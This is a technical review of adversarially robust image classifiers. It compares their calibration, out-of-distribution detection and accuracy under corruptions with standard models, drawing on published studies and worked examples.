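Grabinski and colleagues paired each of 71 robust models from the RobustBench ℓ∞ leaderboard with a standard model of the same architecture. They trained the standard models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 themselves and used an existing one for ImageNet. They then recorded confidence separately for correct and incorrect predictions, on both clean and attacked images.

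On CIFAR-10, the standard models were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, including the wrong ones. The robust models were less confident overall, and much less so when they were wrong. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as a model's average confidence on its wrong predictions, and underconfidence as its average shortfall from 100% confidence on its right ones. By this definition, robust models are consistently less overconfident.

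The two quantities are related to the ECE by an inequality:

| overconfidence × P(wrong) − underconfidence × P(right) | ≤ ECE

The expression between the bars is average confidence minus accuracy. Because most predictions on clean images are correct, underconfidence on correct predictions affects this difference far more than overconfidence on wrong ones. These invented figures show the effect.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Minimum ECE |
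|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 99% | 85% | 98% | 3% |
| Robust | 87% | 65% | 40% | 62% | 25% |

The robust model in this example has less than half the standard model's confidence in its mistakes, which is useful if somebody acts on its answers. Its ECE is about eight times as high because its confidence is far too low on the 87% of its answers that are right. This explains how Croce and colleagues can find robust models worse calibrated while Grabinski and colleagues find them less overconfident.

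The second study also reports ECE values, which appear to contradict the first. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average is 67% for standard models and 19% for robust ones. The robust figure is close to RobustBench's 21%, but the standard one cannot be an ordinary ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate, and most of the standard models had error rates between 4% and 15%. The separate results for right and wrong predictions are more trustworthy. Grabinski and colleagues themselves write that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data.

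Some of their standard models were also weak. The large standard WideResNet-70-16 reached 87.91% clean accuracy, below two robust models with the same architecture (91.10% and 92.23%). Those two robust models were trained with extra data, which none of the standard counterparts had.

### Recognising errors on clean, attacked and corrupted images

Grabinski and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here the AUROC is the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Their figures for six CIFAR-10 models are below. The gradient-free Square Attack represents a kind of attack that the models were not trained against.

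| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust, modified downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust (Carmon and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust, learnable activation function | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

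On clean images, the standard models are slightly better at recognising their own mistakes. Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 models, the two kinds perform about equally. So robust training doesn't seem to improve this ability, even though it lowers a model's confidence in its ordinary mistakes.

Under PGD, the standard models' confidence is far worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the attack leaves them more confident in the wrong ones. The robust models separate the two almost perfectly. Their smoothness probably explains this, since a limited perturbation can only just carry an image across a smooth model's decision boundary, and confidence is low near the boundary. Low confidence could therefore be a sign that someone has tampered with the image. The robust models' advantage is much smaller under the Square Attack, and Grabinski and colleagues suspect that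 these models have partly overfitted to the gradient-based attacks they trained on.

They also tested images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, at the second-highest of five severity levels. Robust models were again much less overconfident. On average they also distinguished their errors from their correct predictions somewhat better, but standard models did this better when the corruption changed the colours or contrast, as fog, brightness and saturation changes do.

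On ImageNet, the robust models had lower overconfidence and lower ECE than the standard ResNet-50, the opposite of RobustBench's result on CIFAR-10. But the comparison included only five robust models, from three teams, and the ECE values come from the same study as the impossible 67%. The standard model was still best at recognising its own errors on clean images. It remains unclear whether robust ImageNet models are better calibrated.

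The table's two robust models with modified components suggest that calibration doesn't depend on adversarial training alone. One filters out high frequencies when downsampling its feature maps, and the other learns the shape of its activation function. Both were confident when right and much less confident when wrong. This evidence is promising but limited to one model of each kind.

### Choosing softer labels

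Calibration and robustness are also connected within a single standard model. According to Grabinski and colleagues, Qin and colleagues (2021) found that a standard model is badly calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. A small perturbation can make the model misclassify an image close to the decision boundary, but the model may be just as confident about that image as about one far from the boundary.

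Their remedy is to give softer labels to training images that are easy to attack. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, say, 90% on every image. The adaptive version lowers it more for easily attacked images and less for the others, so the model learns to be less confident where its predictions are easy to change. Because the method doesn't train on attacked versions of the images, it avoids the source of underconfidence described above.

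Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by Stutz and colleagues (2020), uses attacked images but changes their labels. Clean images keep a target of 100% for the correct class, while the target for attacked images gives every class equal probability. The model can then be confident on clean images, and a confidence threshold can reject attacked ones. But the model is no longer trained to classify attacked images correctly, so its protection depends on the threshold.

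### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Extreme miscalibration can make a weak model appear robust. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with language models that classify short texts.

One experiment used a standard model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Scaling up its logits until it was almost 100% confident in every answer raised its accuracy under a word-substitution attack called PWWS from 20.42% to 59.29%. The scaling did not change the model's prediction on any possible input, so its true robustness could not have changed.

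The attack tries out word changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the correct answer. It fails because confidence is stuck near 100%, so hardly any single change makes a visible difference. This problem affects both attacks that use gradients and attacks that use only the output probabilities. An attacker can fix it by resetting the temperature. They copy the model, choose a temperature that calibrates the copy, find adversarial examples for the copy and then use them on the original.

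| Model | Average confidence on clean texts | Accuracy under PWWS | After the temperature reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.08% | 20.42% | — |
| Same model, logits scaled up | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| PGD adversarial training | 97.56% | 26.70% | — |
| PGD adversarial training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% |

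The last two rows matter most in practice because nobody scaled those logits on purpose, so a developer could easily have mistaken the results for a real improvement. DDi, a published variant of adversarial training, had looked promising on images. Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence on text to a step that normalises gradients during training, and adding this step to ordinary PGD training had the same effect.

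Extreme underconfidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. When the team scaled the logits down until confidence was barely above 50%, the minimum with two classes, accuracy under the PWWS attack rose to 25.17%. Ordinary calibration didn't remove this smaller effect. Accuracy fell to 20.86% only when the attacker searched for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

The underconfidence of robust image models could have inflated their robust accuracy in the same way, but probably not by much. Their confidence is too low but rarely extreme, and rescaling the logits does not hinder AutoAttack's APGD-DLR. The risk of inflation is greater for results that rely on plain PGD.

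A more recent example may be such a case. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images with a softmax temperature of 100, then tested it at the usual temperature of 1. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 rose from 0% to 94.29%, with clean accuracy at 95.05%. That would be about 20 points above the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard, without adversarial training.

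Xuan and colleagues regard this as a genuine gain. They argue that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients intact, but it may well make them vanish. A model trained at T = 100 needs a gap of 500 between two logits to get the same loss as an ordinary model with a gap of 5. At T = 1, a gap of 500 gives the correct class a probability that a computer rounds to 100%. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the probability left for the other classes, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow.

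Their other attack, Carlini–Wagner, supports this explanation. It works on differences between logits, which don't vanish in this way, and it left the model with only 37.32% accuracy. The model's true robust accuracy may be even lower, because the same attack left the ordinary model at 19.19%, while PGD reduced it to zero. Running PGD on the logits divided by 100 would test this explanation directly.

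Some benefit from high training temperatures may still be real. Raina and colleagues trained their text classifier at T = 200 and reset the temperature before attacking it. Its accuracy under PWWS was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% when trained at T = 1, and it lost only about one point of clean accuracy. Because this ten-point gain remained after the reset, it is much more credible than a 94-point gain that nobody has tested this way.

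### Attacks on confidence itself

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its prediction. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) adapts PGD and the Square Attack to lower confidence, raise it or set it at random. The most damaging version lowers confidence when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong. If this version worked perfectly on a model with accuracy q and K classes, the ECE would reach 1 − q/K, since confidence in a prediction can't fall below 1/K.

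They tested a standard ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, using the Square Attack version. None of the attacks changed its accuracy.

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 91.6% |
| Raise confidence | 12.4% | 99.6% |
| Lower confidence | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 51.4% |
| Lower when right, raise when wrong | 60.6% | 50.2% |

Raising confidence does little harm here because the model is already confident and mostly right. Lowering it is also easier. From a starting confidence of about 90%, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. A vision transformer was just as vulnerable, and its ECE rose from 6.4% to 61.6%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the ResNet's ECE rose from 1.9% to 41.9%.

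These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. One detector, which looks for traces of an attack in an image's frequencies, had an AUROC of 1.00 against the normal Square Attack on CIFAR-100 but only 0.71 against the version that lowers confidence. If a system passes uncertain cases to a person, such an attack could send that person far more cases without changing the system's measured accuracy.

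Robust models should resist this better because they are smoother. By Yang and colleagues' figures, an attack can move a TRADES model's logits by only about 0.4 in total, which keeps a confidence of 60% between 50% and 69%. An attack can move the standard model's logits by about 13, enough to change that confidence to almost any value. These estimates are based on average smoothness and don't replace testing the models with real attacks, but they suggest that a robust model's confidence, though too low, is at least hard to manipulate.

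Smoothness is similarly useful for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single confidence figure. In a simple version, the developer finds a threshold that the correct label's probability exceeds on 90% of held-out images. For each new image, the model returns every label whose probability is above that threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated.

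An attacker can break this guarantee by pushing the correct label's probability below the threshold. If no allowed perturbation can lower a label's probability by more than d, lowering the threshold by d restores the guarantee, though the sets become larger and less informative. If the threshold is 0.30 and d is 0.05, the new threshold is 0.25 and the sets may hardly grow. If d is 0.29, the new threshold is 0.01 and the model may return almost every label. The guarantee is therefore nearly useless unless the model is smooth enough to keep d small.

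## Do robust models detect unfamiliar inputs better?

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns one of the ten to any image, even a house number or a patch of woven cloth. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling such unfamiliar images from ordinary ones, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. In most tests, robust models are worse at this than standard models, unless their training also includes unfamiliar images. They do worse even though they are smoother and less confident, which might seem to help.

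People often confuse three abilities: detecting unfamiliar images that nobody has altered, resisting an attacker who alters an image to manipulate its detection score, and proving that no alteration within a set limit can succeed. Robust training usually aims at none of them, since it only teaches a model to classify familiar images correctly under attack.

### Ranking images by confidence

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence as its score and rejects every image that scores below a threshold. As with right and wrong answers, the AUROC measures how well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images without fixing the threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Some studies instead set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. This share is the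 false positive rate, and lower is better.

Here are three invented models, each tested on three familiar and three unfamiliar images, which makes nine pairs.

| Model | Confidence on familiar images | Confidence on unfamiliar images | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 80%, 60% | 70%, 40%, 30% | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| B | 48%, 40%, 30% | 35%, 20%, 15% | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
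| C | 60%, 50%, 35% | 45%, 40%, 20% | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |

Model B is about half as confident as model A on every image, but it ranks the images in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. Model C is less confident than model A on unfamiliar images (35% on average, compared with 47%), but it detects them less well because it is also less confident on familiar images and its confidence scores for the two groups overlap more. The underconfidence of robust models therefore does not by itself help or harm detection.

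Real networks show the same effect. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained a standard and an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and adjusted the temperature of each. The robust model was less confident on unfamiliar images, averaging 55.8% compared with the standard model's 62.0%, but it was worse at detecting them, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.942. A different temperature would not have closed the gap. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how some images rank by confidence, but the paper reports that this barely affects the AUROC.

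### Robust CIFAR-10 models against standard ones

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) gave an early warning in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with PGD adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ limit. They then measured the false positive rates of several detectors, four of which depend on the classifier, on 1,000 unaltered images from each of six unfamiliar sources.

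- ODIN uses confidence, after a temperature adjustment and a small change to the image that raises its confidence.
- Network Agnostophobia and Outlier Exposure also train the classifier on outside images, for which it should spread its probability evenly over the classes.
- The Mahalanobis detector ignores confidence and measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest class.

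The table gives each false positive rate for the standard model and then for the robust one.

| Detector | MNIST digits | ImageNet | Internet photos | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 28.2% → 77.9% | 24.7% → 72.8% | 30.3% → 70.9% | 13.3% → 99.9% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 15.6% → 55.2% | 22.2% → 58.6% | 14.0% → 52.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.5% → 71.9% | 31.1% → 68.6% | 24.6% → 57.6% | 0.0% → 93.7% |
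| Mahalanobis | 8.9% → 9.4% | 7.3% → 46.0% | 76.5% → 73.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

With the three confidence-based detectors, robust training raised the false positive rate on every set of real images by at least 33 percentage points. One pair of networks is weak evidence, but Song and colleagues also tested another standard architecture, DenseNet-100, which gives some idea of how much these rates vary without robust training. On real images, changing the architecture moved them by at most 24 points. The rates on noise were much less stable, and Outlier Exposure's rate on Gaussian noise went from 0.0% to 99.5% with the standard DenseNet. Adversarial training therefore may not have caused the jump to 93.7% in the table.

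In 2021, Croce and colleagues repeated the test on all the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models in their library, using plain confidence and the AUROC. The unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, from SVHN, and from Describable Textures, which shows surface patterns. Models trained with various robust methods again detected unfamiliar images less well than the standard model. Extra training data, which can improve a standard model's detection, did not similarly help the robust models. ℓ2-robust models were generally about as good as the standard one, and a model by Augustin and colleagues was better. Croce and colleagues describe no trend between more and less robust models.

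### Where the loss comes from

Song and colleagues blame the features that robust models learn. They plotted the features from the last convolutional layer using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from the other datasets in the standard model but overlapped considerably with them in the robust model. Such plots can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

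The Mahalanobis detector is a more direct check because it works on features. Its false positive rate on ImageNet rose from 7.3% to 46.0%, which fits the explanation. But on MNIST its rate was still only 9.4%, compared with 77.9% for ODIN. The robust network's features therefore still contain information that separates handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs, but its confidence doesn't reflect that information.

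Reduced accuracy is another possible explanation for weaker detection. A robust model finds more of the familiar images difficult, and its confidence on them may drop into the range of the unfamiliar ones. Augustin and colleagues' comparison is fairly well controlled because the networks share an architecture and training recipe. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.942 for the standard model to 0.927 with adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, and to 0.889 at a limit of 0.5. Clean accuracy also fell, from 96.2% to 94.0% and 90.8%. On SVHN, training at the lower limit reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points and did not reduce the AUROC (0.970, compared with 0.969).

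This would also explain why RobustBench found less harm from ℓ2 training, since ℓ2 models lose less than half as much clean accuracy as ℓ∞ models in Bunzel's comparison. However, robustness and accuracy change together in these experiments, so we can't tell which of the two affects detection. Still, the more robust of two otherwise similar models can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The choice of unfamiliar images also matters a great deal. Augustin and colleagues compared their own model at a limit of 0.5 with an existing one by Engstrom and colleagues that had almost the same clean and robust accuracy. Their model had an average AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.818 for the Engstrom model. They credit their stronger data augmentation, but almost all of the difference comes from uniform noise, one of the six test sets, where the scores were 0.832 and 0.461. On the other five, the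 models differed by less than 0.02.

Smoothness is a less likely cause. A smooth model can't change its confidence abruptly, but unfamiliar photographs usually lie much farther from the training images than the attack limit, so its confidence can still fall over that distance.

### Confidence far from the training data

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's confidence fall as inputs move further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence can instead rise towards 100%.

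1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. If we scale an input up by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same linear function in that region, apart from a constant, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit for almost every direction.
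4. The softmax turns an ever larger gap into a confidence ever closer to 100%.

If two classes' logits start equal and move apart by 0.1 for each unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 100. A softmax temperature of 10 doesn't prevent such high confidence, because the model still reaches it at ten times the distance.

The theorem covers robust ReLU networks as well as standard ones. A robust model may have a gentler slope, but any constant nonzero slope eventually produces a large gap between class scores as the input is scaled up. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which add up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, avoid this behaviour by giving every class nearly the same probability far from the data.

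For images, the remedy is to train the model to have low confidence on noise. Noise images make up half of each training batch, and the loss penalises the model's highest class probability on them. Penalising confidence only at these images still left high confidence nearby. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore uses PGD to find the point of highest confidence within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 from each noise image, and lowers the confidence there. It resembles adversarial training, but the attack starts from unfamiliar inputs.

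### Training on both kinds of image

Augustin and colleagues combined ACET with adversarial training in a method called RATIO. Its objective adds up two attacked losses:

min over θ of E_in [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_in of L(x + δ, y; θ) ] + λ · E_out [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_out of L(x + δ, u; θ) ]

E_in is an average over familiar images with their labels y, and E_out is an average over unfamiliar ones. The target u gives every class equal probability, and λ weights the unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and ε_out was 1. Testing used different unfamiliar images: SVHN, CIFAR-100, photographs of classrooms, ImageNet without the CIFAR-10 classes, and two kinds of noise.

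The table gives average results over these six sets. Robust accuracy is for ε = 0.5. In the last column, an attacker changes each unfamiliar image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1 to make the model as confident as possible.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
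| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO, ε_in = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO, ε_in = 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

RATIO detects unaltered unfamiliar images slightly better than the standard model on average, and attacked ones far better. It also matches or exceeds the robust accuracy of adversarial training. ACET has considerable robust accuracy even though its training never attacks familiar images, so learning to ignore small changes in unfamiliar images apparently carries over to familiar ones.

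The RATIO models' gain over the standard model on unaltered images probably comes from the additional training images and not from robustness, because outlier exposure, which trains on the same unfamiliar images without attacking them, does better than either RATIO model. The gain is also uneven. The RATIO model with ε_in = 0.5 beats the standard one on classrooms and both kinds of noise, but is slightly worse on SVHN (0.965 vs. 0.968), CIFAR-100 (0.908 vs. 0.916) and the ImageNet images (0.905 vs. 0.916). Croce and colleagues, who also tested on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, rated a model by Augustin and colleagues above their own standard model, probably because their standard model had a different architecture and lower clean accuracy.

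With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, RATIO's advantage again came from the classroom and noise images. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, RATIO beat the standard model on all five test sets, including flowers, food, aircraft and cars. The unfamiliar images used in training came from the remaining ImageNet classes, some of which show food, aircraft and cars, so the test images were probably less unfamiliar than they seem.

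RATIO also shows that calibration on familiar images has little to do with detection. Before temperature scaling, the two CIFAR-10 models had an ECE of 25–26% on held-out familiar images, because half of their training images had trained them to make low-confidence predictions. On an equal mixture of familiar images and randomly labelled unfamiliar ones, the ECE of the ε_in = 0.25 model fell from 20.0% to 6.6%, while that of the adversarially trained model rose from 1.1% to 24.2%.

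### Attacks on the detector

The standard model's AUROC of 0.016 under attack means it is nearly always more confident in an altered unfamiliar image than in a familiar one. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) introduced attacks of this kind, which perturb an arbitrary unfamiliar image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Song and colleagues extended these attacks to the whole system, so that the image must both pass the detector and receive the chosen label.

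The attack worked on all the ImageNet pictures against a standard classifier with ODIN. Adversarial training cut the success rate to 20.0% on these pictures and 29.3% on internet photos. The detector still accepted most of the ImageNet pictures when they were unaltered (72.8%), and 49.2% of them after the attack. The attack made passing less likely because it also had to produce a particular label.

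An attacker can also make the detector reject familiar images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that attacks substantially shift the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images. It proposes a defense called the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), a separate network that uses features from a robust classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. A generator produces artificial unfamiliar examples designed to fool the discriminator. These already act as adversarial examples, so training only needs to perturb the familiar images.

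Robust features help models detect unfamiliar inputs, but robust classification alone isn't enough. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) turned adversarially trained classifiers into detectors with three common scoring methods and attacked the detectors at ε = 8/255. ATD did better than these detectors on nearly all datasets. *HALO* (2025) supports this with an artificial two-dimensional problem, where two regions represent classes and two others represent unfamiliar data. Perfect robust classification and perfect robust detection are both possible in this problem, but it suggests that a model must train on attacked points from both the classes and the unfamiliar data to achieve robust detection.

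The best recent results are still modest. *RODEO* (2025) trains on attacked familiar images and on generated unfamiliar ones. For novelty detection, where the detector learns only what normal images look like, it reports an average AUROC of 0.837 on unaltered images and 0.635 under attack. A competing method built on the pretrained image-and-text model CLIP scored 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.003 under attack. *RODEO* gains robustness but scores slightly lower on unaltered images, so users who don't expect an attacker might prefer the CLIP-based method.

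Like robust accuracy, all these attacked scores are only upper bounds. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) is part of a line of work that seeks guarantees instead, which require an upper limit on the model's confidence over every allowed change to an unfamiliar image. Suppose these limits are 85%, 55% and 50% for model A in the invented example. Comparing them with its confidence on the familiar images (95%, 80% and 60%) puts seven of the nine pairs in the right order, so no attack on the unfamiliar images can push the AUROC below about 0.78. Certifying that a classifier's label won't change on familiar images doesn't limit its confidence on unfamiliar ones. In 2020, Augustin and colleagues still considered it an open problem to guarantee all the properties they wanted, including accuracy and reliable confidence.

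### Detectors added to a finished model

Many current detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, examined 16 of them and judged only two, both based on Mahalanobis distance, to be even partially robust to attacks. The attacks target only the classifier, so the study tests whether the detector flags altered images. This differs from the tests above because an altered picture of a cat still shows a familiar kind of object.

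Detectors remain weak at this easier task. *TriScore* (2026) tests its own method and fifteen others on four networks, with ten attacks on each. Its method has the highest AUROC in 27 of the 40 combinations, but averages only 0.621 on the network where it does worst. By the same measure, the best of the other methods reaches 0.594, and several fall below 0.5, which is chance level. An attacker who also targeted the detector could presumably lower these scores further.

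Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use small perturbations to detect unfamiliar images. Their method, PRO, changes each image in several small steps that lower its confidence score and keeps the lowest score it finds. Confidence tends to fall less for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The best version of PRO had an average AUROC over six unfamiliar datasets of 0.918 on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.950 on a network they call adversarially robust. Plain confidence also did better on the second network, at 0.916 compared with 0.898.

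This result is hard to compare with RobustBench's finding, which it appears to reverse, because the "robust" network came from the benchmark's list for common corruptions. It was trained with learning rate rewinding, a network compression method, rather than against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. It also had a different architecture from the standard network. It didn't improve every detector, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.749. On ImageNet, two other corruption-resistant networks made confidence-based detection worse, particularly for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

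Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect real adversarial training to help. If a model's average loss on attacked familiar images is below E, its average confidence on them stays above exp(−E), or 37% for a loss of 1. But PRO also depends on confidence falling easily on unfamiliar images, which the proof doesn't cover. Adversarial training may well make confidence on those images more stable too. In Augustin and colleagues' results, it raised the AUROC under attack from 0.016 to 0.574, even though the model had trained only on familiar images.

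## Are robust models more accurate on corrupted or shifted data?

Noise, blur, fog or a change of camera can make a classifier fail without any attacker. Robust models are more accurate than standard models under some of these changes and less accurate under others. In the best-documented comparison on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by about four percentage points, with large gains on noise and a large loss on fog. On ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 models are less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption reduces their accuracy by less.

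### Corrupted, re-collected and restyled images

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The usual tests fall into three groups.

- **Common corruptions.** CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of the original test images with computer-generated noise, blur, weather or digital effects such as compression, each at five levels of severity.
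- **New test sets.** CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs, which researchers collected by imitating the way the original test sets were made.
- **Changes of source or style.** CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes images from another source. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches with little colour or texture.

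Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if nobody has modified the images. They found that robustness to artificial shifts is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Of the shifts considered here, only the corruptions are artificial.

### The trend among robust models

Croce and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models in their library on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models were often significantly more accurate than standard models, especially those trained under the ℓ2 threat model.

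Croce and colleagues point out that clean accuracy confounds this trend among robust models, because it often rises along with robust accuracy. We would expect a model with higher clean accuracy to do better on CIFAR-10.1 even if robustness made no difference there. Clean accuracy may also explain part of the ℓ2 models' advantage on corruptions, since they lose less of it than ℓ∞ models do.

### Effective robustness

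Taori and colleagues proposed a way to remove this confounder. They collected 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them standard, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original one. The standard models lie close to a line. On ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect, so a standard model's clean accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy very well. Effective robustness, ρ, is the accuracy a model has beyond this prediction:

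ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the fitted line. Taori and colleagues fit it to the log odds of the accuracy a, ln(a / (1 − a)), because the data then lie closer to a straight line than they do with a itself.

A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a bad choice if the training that produced it lowered its accuracy too much overall. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, τ, as the model's accuracy on the shifted data minus that of the model it was derived from.

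In a hypothetical example, a shift halves every standard model's odds of a correct answer. Plotting shifted accuracy against clean accuracy in log odds then gives a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.69. A standard model with 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy. Two robust versions of that model might score as follows.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
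|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0 | — |
| Robust A | 45% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 66.7% | +5.3 | −9.8 |
| Robust B | 60% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 | −6.8 |

Of the two robust models, model B has both the higher robust accuracy and the higher accuracy on shifted data, which matches the trend in RobustBench. But model B's shifted accuracy is exactly what its clean accuracy predicts, and only model A does better than its clean accuracy predicts. The standard model is more accurate on the shifted data than either, so it is the better choice for somebody who expects this shift and no attacker.

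### Gains and losses by corruption

Averages over many corruptions hide large differences between them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared a standard and an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, averaging the results for each corruption over its five severities.

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change in points |
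|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | −9.01 |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | +23.40 |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | +15.02 |
| Impulse noise | 54.28% | 68.81% | +14.53 |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | +12.14 |
| Speckle noise | 70.41% | 81.83% | +11.42 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73% | 82.13% | +9.40 |
| JPEG compression | 80.09% | 85.41% | +5.32 |
| Zoom blur | 80.46% | 82.79% | +2.33 |
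| Motion blur | 80.79% | 80.45% | −0.34 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56% | 83.55% | −1.01 |
| Snow | 85.05% | 82.58% | −2.47 |
| Elastic distortion | 86.00% | 81.75% | −4.25 |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | −5.25 |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | −7.88 |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | −17.34 |
| Average of the 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | +3.67 |

Corrupting the images lowers the robust model's accuracy by 6 points on average, compared with 19 for the standard model. But the robust model is 9 points less accurate on clean images, so it is more accurate than the standard model on only 8 of the 15 corruptions. Fog clearly harms it, but changes in brightness don't seem to do it any particular harm, since it trails the standard model by less on those images than on clean ones.

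Whether the robust model is better overall depends on how we average. Its average accuracy is higher than the standard model's, but its mean corruption error (mCE), a common summary, is worse, at 108 compared with 100. The mCE divides a model's error rate on each corruption by the standard model's and averages the ratios, expressed as percentages. The robust model's extra errors on fog and brightness therefore count heavily, because the standard model makes few errors there. On fog, the error rate is 10.03% for the standard model and 27.37% for the robust model, a ratio of 2.7. On glass blur, the rates are 43.23% and 19.83%, a ratio of 0.46.

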